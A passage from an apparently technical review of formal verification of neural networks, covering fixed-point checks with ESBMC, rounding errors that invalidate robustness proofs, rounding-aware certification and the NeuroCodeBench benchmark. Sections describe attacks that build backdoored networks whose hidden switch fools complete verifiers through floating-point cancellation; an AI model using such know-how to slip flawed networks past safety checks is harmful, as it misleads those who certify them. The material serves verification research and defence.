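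Interval analysis helped more with coverage, reducing the average time for the 200 images from 25 to 15 minutes. In their introduction, Sena and colleagues claim an order-of-magnitude speed-up for these checks, but the times they report give factors of 1.4 to 1.8. They also set the threshold $d$ for a value change to 1, which even a neuron whose potential stays the same meets, because its ratio is 1.

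They then left an input unknown, so that ESBMC had to search for a value that raised coverage. For a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, they asserted that no input in a given range raises coverage to 50%. ESBMC found a counterexample for the sign-value measure in under a second and showed within half a minute that none exists for the other three coverage measures. A tester could use such counterexamples as new test inputs.

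Sena and colleagues compared ESBMC with Neurify, a network verifier that uses floating-point arithmetic, to study the effect of the number format. The network classifies handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 24 neurons. Each of the ten properties puts an upper bound on one output. Neurify reported that all ten hold, but ESBMC reported four violations in the formats ⟨8, 8⟩ and ⟨16, 16⟩. Rounding could explain the difference if the bounds are close to the network's true outputs, but the paper doesn't give the margins.

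The results for the shorter formats are hard to interpret. One property requires an output of at most −18.77, and ESBMC reported that it holds in the format ⟨2, 2⟩. But two integer bits can't represent any number below −4, so no output could be as low as −18.77. The bound may have overflowed when the program converted it. Whatever the cause, a verdict about a network that overflows is little evidence of how rounding affects it.

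### The example neuron in fixed-point arithmetic

The neuron $y = \text{ReLU}(0.3\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2 - 0.55)$ shows how much such verdicts depend on the details of the arithmetic. The property is again that $y$ is greater than 0 for inputs between 0.95 and 1. Suppose the program rounds every constant, input and product to the nearest value in its format.

With two or three fractional bits, the property fails as before. The weights become 0.25, the bias becomes −0.5 and every permitted input rounds to 1, so the products need no rounding and the output is 0.

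With four fractional bits, the weight is 5/16, the bias is −9/16, and the smallest stored input is 15/16. Each product is

$$\frac{5}{16} \cdot \frac{15}{16} = \frac{4.6875}{16}$$

which rounds to 5/16. The smallest output is therefore $5/16 + 5/16 - 9/16 = 1/16$, and the property holds.

The earlier calculation for this neuron gave the opposite result for four bits, because that program kept the exact sum and rounded it down once at the end. The constants and inputs are the same in both versions:

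| Rounding with four fractional bits | Smallest output | Property |
|---|---|---|
| each product, to the nearest value | 1/16 | holds |
| each product, down | 0 | fails |
| only the final sum, to the nearest value | 0 | fails |
| only the final sum, down | 0 | fails |

The verifier must apply the same rounding rule as the device, at the same points in the calculation. With five bits, the property fails again even when the program rounds each product to the nearest value. The smallest stored input is then 30/32, each product rounds to 9/32, and the bias of −18/32 cancels their sum. With six bits, the smallest output is 1/64 and the property holds.

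The group's own example also depends on the rounding rule. It is a small network with the output

$$\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 4x_2)$$

and a requirement that the output be at least 2.7 for the input (0.749, 0.498). Exact arithmetic gives 2.745. With six fractional bits, Sena and colleagues get about 2.687 and report a violation. That number results from cutting off the extra bits of each input. Rounding the inputs to the nearest value gives 2.75, which meets the requirement.

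### Making the formulas easier to solve

In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, the group moved from CUDA to single-threaded C. They used the vowel network and an even smaller one with seven hidden tanh neurons, which identifies three species of iris from four measurements. Most of the paper is about techniques for simplifying the formula before the solver starts.

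Interval analysis now came mainly from Frama-C, a separate analysis tool for C, whose results the group inserted into the program as `assume` lines. For the neuron in exact arithmetic, each product lies between 0.285 and 0.3, so the sum `s` lies between 0.02 and 0.05 after the program subtracts 0.55. The inserted line would be

```c
assume(s >= 0.02f && s <= 0.05f);
```

With this information, ESBMC can deduce that the condition `s > 0` is always true. Simplification then replaces the if-then-else for the ReLU with its first branch, so the formula has one fewer case. In this example, the interval alone is enough to prove the property.

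Slicing removes every equation from the formula that can't affect the assertion. If a network has three outputs and the assertion concerns only one, slicing removes the calculations used only for the other two. ESBMC also uses constant propagation, which replaces variables with their values where these are already known.

To measure the effects, the group switched off one technique after another, without switching the earlier ones back on. They did this for two robustness properties of the letter "A" in the format ⟨3, 4⟩, one with a small input region and one with a larger region. The times are in seconds:

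| Switched off | Small region, with Frama-C | Small region, without | Larger region, with Frama-C | Larger region, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 36.6 | 104.1 | 909.2 | 1,162.0 |
| constant propagation | 36.5 | 111.5 | 909.2 | 1,156.8 |
| simplification as well | 1,614.6 | 3,584.6 | 3,429.5 | 1,262.0 |
| slicing as well | 4,517.0 | 4,544.2 | 4,459.8 | 4,571.9 |

Constant propagation hardly matters, because a network's inputs are unknown and few intermediate values are constant. Simplification made a large difference in three of the four cases. Slicing also helped, but the group measured its effect only with simplification off, so the table doesn't show what slicing adds to an otherwise normal run. The results come from single runs on two properties, and another table in the paper lists 34 seconds instead of 909 for what appears to be the same check of the larger region.

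On the vowel network in single precision, 17 searches found a counterexample in a recorded time both with and without Frama-C's intervals. The intervals made 12 of these searches faster and five slower. One of the slower searches took 1,358 seconds with the intervals and 133 without. Three other checks finished with the intervals but timed out without them.

### Optimisations that change the answer

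Frama-C's intervals changed ESBMC's results in these experiments, though an interval that is true in every execution can only make a search faster. With the intervals, ESBMC found no counterexample for *Iris virginica*, one of the three species, until the input region reached size 50. Without them, it found counterexamples from size 8 upwards. Similarly, the smallest region for the letter "A" appeared safe with the intervals but had a counterexample without them.

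At least one result in each of these pairs must be wrong. Either the intervals excluded real executions, which would make the check unsound, or the counterexamples found without them were spurious. The group reports validating all adversarial cases in MATLAB. If that included these cases, the intervals made the check miss real violations.

An assumed range that is even slightly too narrow can make ESBMC miss violations. In 2020, Sena and colleagues published pseudocode for a sigmoid function in which one branch handles table positions of 4,000 and above, but the assumption they added to that branch requires a position of at least 4,001. Given the pseudocode as printed, ESBMC would discard every execution in which the position is exactly 4,000, including any that violates the property.

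The 2021 paper also uses expression balancing. A dot product normally adds its terms one after another, as in $((a + b) + c) + d$. Balancing arranges the additions as a tree, as in $(a + b) + (c + d)$, which shortens the longest chain of operations. The group considers the two forms equivalent. This is true in fixed-point arithmetic if the program rounds each product before adding, and both forms wrap around in the same way if the sum overflows. In floating point, the two forms can round differently, as the example with $2^{24}$ and 1 showed, so ESBMC would be checking a slightly different program from the one in the source file.

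The group also compared number formats. For the iris network, the average time was 142 seconds with ⟨3, 4⟩, 124 seconds with ⟨7, 8⟩ and 1,065 seconds with ⟨15, 16⟩. For the vowel network, it rose from 344 to 532 and then 634 seconds. They concluded that coarser formats make verification faster, and noted that this seemed to contradict Henzinger and colleagues' result that quantisation makes verification harder. The two results do not conflict, because Henzinger and colleagues' theorem depends on numbers of exponential width.

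They also concluded that the format often changes the verdict, but the data support this less well. The ⟨3, 4⟩ format can't hold the iris network's values, which reach about 23. The group calculated that the network needs at least six integer bits, so overflow may explain some of the changes. With ⟨15, 16⟩, neighbouring values are only 1/65,536 apart, so the verdicts should be nearly the same as in single precision. Yet they differ for seven of the 35 properties with a verdict in both formats. Three of the seven concern the same flower with input regions of increasing size, and it seems unlikely that all three are close enough to the limit for such small errors to matter. Two of the paper's tables also give opposite verdicts for several single-precision iris runs with identical times.

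### Lookup tables and soundness

The exponential in sigmoid and tanh is expensive for a solver, so the group replaced both functions with tables of precomputed values. In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, they prove a bound on the error. Suppose the slope of a function never exceeds $\lambda$ on an interval of length $L$. A table with $N$ evenly spaced entries divides the interval into steps of length $L/(N-1)$, and within one step the function can change by at most $\lambda L/(N-1)$. To keep the error below $\epsilon$, it is therefore enough that

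$$N \ge 1 + \frac{L\lambda}{\epsilon}$$

The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so keeping the error to at most 0.01 between −20 and 20 requires $1 + 40 \cdot 0.25/0.01 = 1{,}001$ entries. Outside that range the function is within about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ of 0 or 1, so one entry on each side is enough.

The theorem bounds the error of one activation, but that doesn't make the verdict sound. The entries of this table are 0.04 apart, so if the program rounds its input to the nearest entry, every input between 0 and 0.019 gives sigmoid(0), which is exactly 0.5. The table then satisfies the property that the output never exceeds 0.502 on this range. The real sigmoid reaches about 0.5047, so the verifier reports an unsafe function as safe.

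In a network, the error can grow from layer to layer. A neuron that adds ten activations with weights of size 2 can be off by $10 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.01 = 0.2$ if each activation is off by 0.01.

In all three experimental papers, the group discusses the risk that a table might produce a false adversarial case, but not the risk of a false "safe" result. The group checked each counterexample in MATLAB, but this check cannot catch a false "safe" result because there is no counterexample to check.

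A proof with a lookup table is valid if the deployed program uses the same table, which is common on small devices. Otherwise the error has to be part of the proof. One way is to let the model return any value within $\epsilon$ of the table entry:

```c
float y = nondet_float();
assume(y >= table[i] - eps && y <= table[i] + eps);
```

The real function is then always among the possibilities, so a "safe" verdict also applies to it, apart from rounding errors in the bounds. However, the search is harder and can produce false alarms. Pulina and Tacchella had already used this idea in 2010, enclosing the logistic curve in boxes.

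The group recommends that $\epsilon$ be much smaller than the spacing of the number format. The ready-made tables in their later tool don't meet this recommendation with either eight or sixteen fractional bits. They have errors of up to 0.002, which is about half the spacing with eight bits and 131 times the spacing with sixteen.

### QNNVerifier and CEG4N

The later tool is QNNVerifier, which the group released as open source in 2021. It accepts networks from ONNX, Keras, TensorFlow and NNet files, as well as C code. According to *QNNVerifier*, a check has five steps:

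1. The tool converts the network to C.
2. The user adds `assume` and `assert` lines for the property.
3. Frama-C computes the intervals, and the tool inserts them as assumptions.
4. The tool replaces the arithmetic with fixed-point models and the activation functions with lookup tables.
5. ESBMC checks the result.

The order of steps 3 and 4 is a problem. If Frama-C analyses the program before the tool changes the arithmetic, the intervals describe the original program. For the example neuron, the inserted assumption would be that `s` lies between 0.02 and 0.05. With three fractional bits, `s` is 0 for every permitted input, so the assumption excludes every execution. ESBMC would then report that the property holds, although the fixed-point neuron violates it for every permitted input. Computing the intervals after step 4, as the group's other 2021 paper describes, would avoid this.

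The group found that ESBMC ran considerably faster with Yices than with Bitwuzla or Boolector, which took almost the same time as each other, and that most runs with Z3 could not finish. A timeout with one solver is therefore weak evidence that ESBMC can't handle a network.

The tool paper also withdraws part of the earlier conclusion about number formats. It reports that longer formats take more time only below 16 bits and only for some properties, and that the format made no relevant difference to safety.

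The paper reports that the tool is faster than Marabou and about as fast as Neurify on networks from the ACAS Xu benchmark. This would be impressive because ESBMC also models rounding, but the paper gives no times or numbers of solved properties for this comparison. It also describes the benchmark network as having 300 neurons in each of six layers, whereas an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in total.

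The 2021 study had raised the question of how few bits a network can use and still make the right decisions. CEG4N, a 2022 tool by some of the same researchers, searches for an answer in two alternating steps. It first looks for the smallest number of bits with which the quantised network gives the same answers as the original on a set of examples. A verifier then searches the permitted input range for a case where the two networks disagree. If it finds one, CEG4N adds it to the examples and tries again. If none exists, the networks agree on the entire range.

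For the example neuron, such a search could stop at one fractional bit, where the output is always 0.5. The real neuron's output is at most 0.05, so the quantised version preserves the yes/no answer, but its output is too high by at least 0.45.

### The limits of tests by a tool's own developers

The group that built the tool also trained the vowel network, wrote the models of NVIDIA's libraries and chose the properties. This matters least for the counterexamples, because the group checked them separately in MATLAB. Those checks are convincing evidence that the tool can find real faults in small networks.

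None of the four papers describes an independent check of the proofs behind the "safe" verdicts, and the disagreements over Frama-C's intervals suggest that some of the verdicts are wrong. Test programs with known answers would have shown which ones.

The experiments also provide little evidence about larger networks. In 2020, Sena and colleagues reported that they could not check larger networks in their adversarial tests because the formulas exceeded the solvers' limits. The later optimisations cut many checks of the vowel network from days to minutes, but that network has fewer than 20 neurons. Whether the same techniques would be enough for thousands of neurons depends on how many ReLUs the intervals can settle in advance, and intervals generally widen with each layer.

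## Demonstrations that rounding can break a proof

ESBMC models rounding, but most network verifiers do not. The benefit depends on how often a property proved over the real numbers fails in the program that runs.

### A function that should never decrease

SoftSign is an activation function that some developers use as a cheaper replacement for the sigmoid:

$$\text{softsign}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + |x|}$$

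Over the real numbers it never decreases. In single precision it does, as Manino and colleagues show with two inputs near 15:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286102294921875 | 0.937499940395355224609375 |

The output drops because of rounding in the denominator. Between 8 and 16, single-precision values are $2^{-20}$ apart, and the second input is three of these steps above 15. Adding 1 takes it past 16, where the spacing doubles. The exact sum, $16 + 3 \cdot 2^{-20}$, lies halfway between two representable values, and the computer rounds it up to $16 + 4 \cdot 2^{-20}$. The numerator therefore grows by three steps and the denominator by four, which is enough to make the quotient smaller. With exact arithmetic, the output would have risen by about $10^{-8}$, less than a fifth of the gap between neighbouring single-precision values near 0.9375.

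A proof that SoftSign never decreases therefore holds for the mathematical function but not for the C code. The drop is only $6 \times 10^{-8}$. If the property allowed the output to fall by up to $10^{-6}$, it would hold in single precision too, because each evaluation rounds only twice and can't move the output that far. In general, rounding breaks a proof only if it moves the output by more than the property's margin. An attacker can therefore look for inputs with a tiny margin, or build a network with large rounding errors.

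### Test images at the edge of a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for tiny margins. They trained small convolutional networks to be robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates the network into a mixed-integer program for the solver Gurobi. The margin here is the score of the network's answer minus the highest other score. For each test image, their attack had three steps:

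1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Darkening it very slightly more would have made the proof fail.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the worst image within the permitted distance of the darkened one. Its margin was close to zero.
3. They added random changes of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to small patches of that image, keeping each change that lowered the margin, until rounding tipped the network into a different answer.

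Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five implementations of convolution from PyTorch, 320 cases in all, and succeeded in 82. They succeeded on some images with every implementation. The Winograd algorithm, which is fast but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes. An image that worked against one implementation did not necessarily work against another, so they ran the search separately for each.

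Such images exist for practically every classifier. Jia and Rinard prove that if a continuous network robustly assigns one image to a class and assigns another image to a different class, then some image between them has a worst-case margin that is positive but arbitrarily small. The 82 successes don't measure how often verified networks fail in use, because the attack picks the images where failure is most likely. In many of the other 238 cases, the attack failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before the search got close enough to the edge of robustness.

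The experiment also does not separate the solver's rounding errors from the network's. Gurobi computes in double precision, so some of MIPVerify's proofs may have been wrong even about the real-valued network.

False proofs were harder to obtain from looser verifiers. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose for images so close to the limit of robustness. To get a false proof from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design the network as well. They chose one neuron's bias so that, in exact arithmetic, its maximum input over the whole region was zero. CROWN proved that the neuron never activates, but rounding activated it in all five implementations.

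### Networks with a hidden switch

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks in which rounding makes an enormous difference. The central neuron computes

$$\text{ReLU}(\omega b - \omega + 1)$$

where $\omega$ is a huge weight, such as $10^{17}$, and $b$ is 1 if a secret trigger is present in the input. With the trigger, the exact result is 1. The network adds the bias last when it runs, so it gets $\omega - \omega + 1 = 1$, and the switch turns on. But if a solver adds the 1 to $\omega$ first, the 1 disappears, because double-precision values near $10^{17}$ are 16 apart. The solver then gets 0 and finds that the switch never turns on.

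MIPVerify missed the switch with all three solvers tried, for every tested setting of the simple network. A weight of $10^{17}$ is easy to spot, but it can be disguised by spreading it over 20 or 50 layers of modest weights. MIPVerify also missed the switch in most of these disguised networks.

They then added the switch to a digit classifier as a backdoor. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network reports the next digit instead of the right one. Every test image has a triggered version within the permitted distance of 0.1, so the correct robust error is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

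Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence: changing every weight at random by about one part in a billion before verifying. This barely affects ordinary networks, but it stops the two huge weights from cancelling. About half the time, the change permanently disables the backdoor. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the test images.

This attack exploits an error in the verifier. The backdoor exists over the real numbers, so a verifier with exact arithmetic would find it. In 2025, Szász and colleagues, from the same research group, published a harder case in which networks are harmless over the real numbers but misbehave in a particular deployment environment. The networks detect features of that environment, such as the precision or the order of its additions, and switch their behaviour when they find them.

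A network can do this with the earlier sum of 1, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$, which comes to 0 or 1 in single precision depending on the order of the additions. If a neuron computes this sum, the network could classify normally when the neuron outputs 1 and swap its classes when it outputs 0. A proof over the real numbers covers only the normal classification, because the exact sum is always 1.

All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable to attacks of this kind, including those that are sound over the real numbers.

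### How much this matters for ordinary networks

A company that certifies other people's networks should take these attacks seriously, because whoever submits a network can choose its weights. A developer who trains a network in the usual way and then verifies it has less reason to worry, because no one has picked the weights to fool the verifier.

The best direct comparison is Murray's (2026) *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Murray tested MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that an existing certifier had proved robust around many test images. The certifier computes with exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified it, so its own arithmetic couldn't cause false proofs. However, it assumed that the network also computes exactly.

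Murray first searched for any false proof, and stopped after finding 30 for each network. These involved distances between $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, far too small to matter in practice. A second search used real test images and the usual distances, such as 0.3 for MNIST, and found no false proofs for any of the three networks. The search was not exhaustive, so this is good evidence but not a guarantee.

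Murray then tampered with the MNIST network by adding a million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing over the real numbers, but single-precision values near a million are 1/16 apart, so the subtraction leaves rounding errors behind. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these certified images, Murray found a nearby image that the network classifies differently. The same trick produced 204 false proofs on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images it certified.

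Natural training produced no detectable problems at normal distances, but a change that hardly affected accuracy produced hundreds. Accuracy tests are therefore a poor way to tell whether a network is safe from rounding errors.

Manino and colleagues provide a second measurement. They translated two benchmarks from the network verification competition, VNN-COMP, into C and ran the known counterexamples on the code. For two of the 208 unsafe tasks, about 1%, none of the known counterexamples worked in C (five for one task and six for the other). This is the less dangerous kind of mismatch, where the real-valued network was supposedly unsafe but the C code might be safe. Nobody checked the "safe" tasks for the opposite mismatch, and Manino and colleagues write that they had to trust those verdicts. Rounding in the C code may not explain both of the mismatches they found. Earlier editions of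 the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small amount, so the ones that failed in C may never have been strictly valid.

That allowance created its own problem, which the organizers of VNN-COMP 2026 tried to fix. Ladner and colleagues explain that relaxing the constraints changes the question. One tool could prove the original property while another gave a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both could count as correct. Under the new rules, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the constraints exactly. The organizers run the network on it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, and look at the output:

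- If the output satisfies the counterexample's constraints exactly, the counterexample is valid and overturns any claim that the property holds.
- If it misses them by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's "safe" verdict.

The rule shows that borderline cases come up often enough to need a policy, though not how often. It also doesn't settle whether proofs should be judged by real or floating-point arithmetic. Suppose a tool correctly proves a property over the real numbers, but rounding in ONNX Runtime pushes one output just over the limit. The counterexample is then valid under the rules, and the tool loses points for a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in such cases can depend on how a program runs the network.

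### Error margins, outward rounding and exact solvers

The easiest response to rounding error is to prove slightly more than necessary. One could verify a network for a distance of 0.1 and claim robustness only for 0.09999, or require the winning score to lead by some small amount. Jia and Rinard warn that a guessed margin guarantees nothing, because the verifier's errors may exceed it and an attacker can scale the network's scores.

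A margin is sufficient if the rounding error is provably smaller. The neuron from the C example, $y = \text{ReLU}(0.3\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2 - 0.55)$, has a margin of 0.02. Each product is at most about 0.3, each partial sum is at most about 0.6, and every operation rounds by at most one part in $2^{24}$. The total error is below $10^{-7}$ regardless of the order in which the program adds the terms. The property therefore holds in single precision, and proving it doesn't require a solver to model the arithmetic bit by bit.

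Verifiers that use outward rounding calculate a lower and an upper bound for every value, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. This accounts for rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic. It also covers the network's rounding if the verifier follows the same operations as the program, but not necessarily otherwise. If the verifier adds 1, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$ from left to right, it gets the interval from 0 to 2, which contains the output of every order. If it adds the two large terms first, it gets exactly 1, while a program that adds from left to right outputs 0. The verifier's result is still sound for the real-valued sum, but it misses the program's output, which is how a network like those of Szász and colleagues can fool the verifier.

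Jia and Rinard therefore suggest documenting which implementations a sound verifier's results apply to. Switching to the Winograd algorithm, or to an accelerator that uses the 16-bit format bfloat16, would invalidate a proof for ordinary single-precision convolution.

Integer programming can also take rounding into account. Jia and Rinard discuss two versions:

- An exact solver works with fractions and makes no rounding errors. The verifier would also have to derive the integer program exactly, and the result would hold only for a network that computes exactly, which no deep learning library they knew of offered.
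- A conservative solver rounds its bounds in the safe direction. This should be faster, but the integer program also has to allow for the network's own rounding, so it depends on the implementation in the same way as outward rounding.

When they wrote, nobody had applied either kind of solver to neural networks.

They also suggest removing the rounding error from the network. If every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$, then their exact dot product is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. As long as the program's error is less than half of $s_0 s_1$, rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact result. Every implementation within that error limit then gives the same output, whatever its order of operations. However, developers have to train and deploy a quantised network.

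### Certifying the rounded network

Murray's method adds a proven bound on rounding error to a fast kind of robustness proof. The original proof uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how quickly the margin can change as the input changes. If the margin at $x$ is greater than $L\varepsilon$, it can't fall to zero within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

A network that rounds has no useful Lipschitz constant, since its output can jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost equal. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-valued network and accounts for rounding separately. The new condition is

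$$\hat{m}(x) > L\varepsilon + E_{\text{ctr}} + E_{\text{ball}}$$

where $\hat{m}(x)$ is the margin of the network as it actually runs. The argument goes from the rounded network to the real-valued one and back:

1. The real-valued margin at $x$ may be lower than the measured one by up to $E_{\text{ctr}}$.
2. Moving from $x$ to any input within distance $\varepsilon$ lowers the real-valued margin by at most $L\varepsilon$.
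3. Running the network with rounding at the new input lowers the margin by at most another $E_{\text{ball}}$.

Suppose the measured margin is 1, $L$ is 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. Then $L\varepsilon$ is 0.6, and the proof succeeds if the two rounding terms add up to less than 0.4.

To find the rounding terms, Murray bounds the total error $D_\ell$ after each layer $\ell$:

$$D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell$$

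Here $\alpha_\ell$ limits how much the layer can amplify the error it receives, and $\beta_\ell$ limits the new error it adds. The new error grows with the size of the layer's inputs and the number of terms in its dot products. For $n$ terms, the error is at most a fraction $(1+u)^n - 1$ of the sum of their absolute values, ignoring extremely small numbers, which the method handles separately. In single precision $u$ is $2^{-24}$, so for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image the fraction is about 0.005%. In 16-bit half precision $u$ is $2^{-11}$ and the fraction is about 47%, which is too large to be useful, and the method certifies nothing at that precision. The method also checks that no number overflows, because the error bounds don't apply if one does.

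The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Murray could certify in single precision. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters. In the last column, measurements from running the network in double precision replace some of the worst-case estimates.

| Network | Ignoring rounding | Including rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
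| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

Accounting for rounding eliminates few certificates except on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images have many more input values, which makes the rounding bound larger, and the distance being certified is smaller. The network's size doesn't explain the difference, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture and lost only 1.16 percentage points. The lost certificates may still be correct, since the bounds assume the worst case at every layer.

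The method rejected every false proof from Murray's earlier searches. It certified nothing on the tampered networks at the usual distances, which is the safe answer. Each check takes milliseconds on a laptop.

Murray also tried ERAN, an existing verifier that includes rounding in its bounds. In single precision, ERAN proved almost nothing on four of the five image networks. The comparison isn't exact because ERAN measures distance differently, but it suggests that sound rounding bounds can be too loose to be useful.

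Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified. AI tools helped write both, which matters more for the Python code because Rocq checks the proofs.

### What remains for a code-level check

Murray's method makes it unnecessary to check rounding in the code when verifying the robustness of fully connected networks whose activations, such as ReLU, introduce no rounding. The hardware must round each operation to the nearest value, the IEEE 754 default, and must keep very small numbers instead of replacing them with zero. Murray extends the theory to hardware that does replace them, but hasn't checked that part in Rocq. The method works for any order of additions in a dot product.

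The method is stronger than a code-level proof on that last point, because ESBMC follows the order of operations in the C source, and a compiler with an option such as `-ffast-math` may change that order. If it does, ESBMC's proof covers a different calculation from the one that runs.

The other replies depend on further conditions. Outward rounding can replace a code-level check only if the verifier's bounds cover the program's operations and the order in which it performs them. An exact integer program works only if the network also computes exactly. An unproven margin is never enough. Quantisation works whatever the order of operations, but only if the error limit holds on the hardware.

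A bit-precise check is still useful for properties with no margin, such as the claim that SoftSign never decreases. It is also useful for networks with tanh or sigmoid, which Murray's method excludes. It can also catch mistakes unrelated to rounding, such as memory errors or a weight matrix that a conversion tool stored in the wrong order.

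## Software verifiers tested on neural network code with known answers

NeuroCodeBench is a collection of C programs, each with an assertion about a neural network or one of its parts and a label stating whether the assertion holds. The labels let researchers check a verifier's "safe" verdicts as well as its counterexamples. Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) presented the first version, with 607 assertions, in *NeuroCodeBench*. Citing two papers from their own group, they noted that earlier work was an unreliable source of correct answers because it relied on the verdicts of a single tool.

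Manino and colleagues published the second version, which has 912 programs, in 2025. They used it to test eight software verifiers, including ESBMC and CBMC, and revised the study in 2026.

### From a network to a C program

PyTorch and TensorFlow combine several programming languages and an interpreter. Developers can easily test such a system, but automatic verifiers can't analyse it. The benchmark therefore uses the plain C code that onnx2c and keras2c produce. The keras2c code also needs a C library that implements Keras's layers. Each converter sets the order of the additions, and the assertions apply to the resulting C program.

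The programs follow the format of the software verification competition, SV-COMP. Each harness calls a function named `reach_error` if the property fails, and the verifier has to determine whether any execution can reach that call.

The competition requires a single file that doesn't depend on a particular compiler or on undefined behaviour. Manino and colleagues merge the harness, the network and any libraries into one file, run it through a preprocessor, remove compiler-specific annotations and check that the result still compiles. This format let them run every verifier with the settings its developers had tuned for the competition.

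### How the labels were chosen

The nine categories range from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters:

| Category | Safe | Unsafe | Basis for the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths functions | 42 | 16 | exhaustive testing |
| Activation functions | 44 | 13 | exhaustive testing |
| Single layers | 43 | 43 | construction |
| Hopfield networks | 46 | 34 | construction |
| Encoded SAT formulas | 48 | 48 | construction |
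| Polynomial approximation | 48 | 48 | exhaustive testing |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 54 | 54 | construction |
| Probability density | 22 | 13 | network verifiers; counterexamples replayed in C |
| Reinforcement learning | 103 | 193 | network verifiers; counterexamples replayed in C |

**Exhaustive testing** works for a function of one `float` because there are only about 4.3 billion possible inputs. It also works for the 16 networks that approximate a polynomial, since each has a single input. Manino and colleagues ran each of these networks on every `float` between −2 and 3, about two billion values, and found the input with the largest error. The assertions cover a small interval around that input and limit how far the network's output may be from a straight-line approximation of the polynomial. Each network has six limits, each twice the one before. The assertion fails for the three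 limits below the true maximum error and holds for the three above it.

The activation function GLU takes two inputs and so has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible input pairs, too many to test exhaustively. Its six labels must therefore rest on some further argument, which the study doesn't explain.

**Construction** means choosing a program whose answer follows from its design. To produce an unsatisfiable SAT formula, Manino and colleagues start from $x_1 \land \lnot x_1$ and repeatedly replace a clause $c$ with the two clauses $c \lor x_k$ and $c \lor \lnot x_k$, which together are equivalent to $c$, so the formula stays unsatisfiable. Replacing each original clause once gives the four-clause formula used earlier to show how a network can encode SAT. For a satisfiable formula, they first choose an assignment and then add only clauses it satisfies.

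The Hopfield networks restore corrupted signs. Suppose a network has four inputs, of which three are 1 and the first may be anything from −1 to 1. In the first round, each neuron applies SoftSign to its own input. In later rounds, each neuron adds up all four previous outputs and applies SoftSign to the sum. The outputs in the worst and best cases are:

| Round | First input is −1 | First input is 1 |
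|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 each |
| 2 | 0.5 each | 0.667 each |
| 3 | 0.667 each | 0.727 each |
| 4 | 0.727 each | 0.744 each |

No weight is negative and SoftSign never decreases in exact arithmetic, so any other first input gives a result between these two. An assertion that the final outputs are at least 0.72 is therefore safe, and one that they are at least 0.73 is unsafe. But SoftSign can decrease slightly in single precision, as the earlier example near 15 showed, so the argument is rigorous for the C program only if the bound allows for these decreases.

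The Lipschitz-bounded networks have a constant of 1, so the output can't change by more than the distance between two input vectors. Each input may differ from −1.5 by at most 0.1. With four inputs, the farthest corner is 0.2 from the centre, so an assertion that the output rises at most 0.2 above its value at the centre must hold.

For the unsafe versions, Manino and colleagues tried ten million random inputs and set limits based on the highest output they found. One of the three limits for each network requires the output not to exceed that highest value, so the assertion fails only if some untested input gives a higher output. This is very likely, because random samples rarely hit the exact maximum, but the samples don't prove it.

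**Network verifiers** supplied the answers for the last two categories, whose networks come from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP. Running the known counterexamples on the C code confirmed the 206 "unsafe" labels. The 125 "safe" labels, more than a quarter of all the safe ones, are taken on trust from tools that reason about real numbers. This hardly affects the results below, because only CBMC reached any verdicts on these networks, and it reached only 80 verdicts.

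Many labels also assume that the functions in C's `math.h` round correctly. For example, the benchmark includes the property $e^x \ge x + 1$, which also holds in single precision if rounding is correct. When $x$ is close to 0, the two sides usually round to the same value, so the property would fail if a library returned the next smaller `float` for $e^x$.

Users of the benchmark's first version reported nine faulty files, including the two described at the start, which have no admissible inputs. Two others had a reversed inequality. Manino and colleagues then found a Hopfield network with the wrong label, because its output approaches 1 without reaching it for every input.

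### Eight tools on 912 programs

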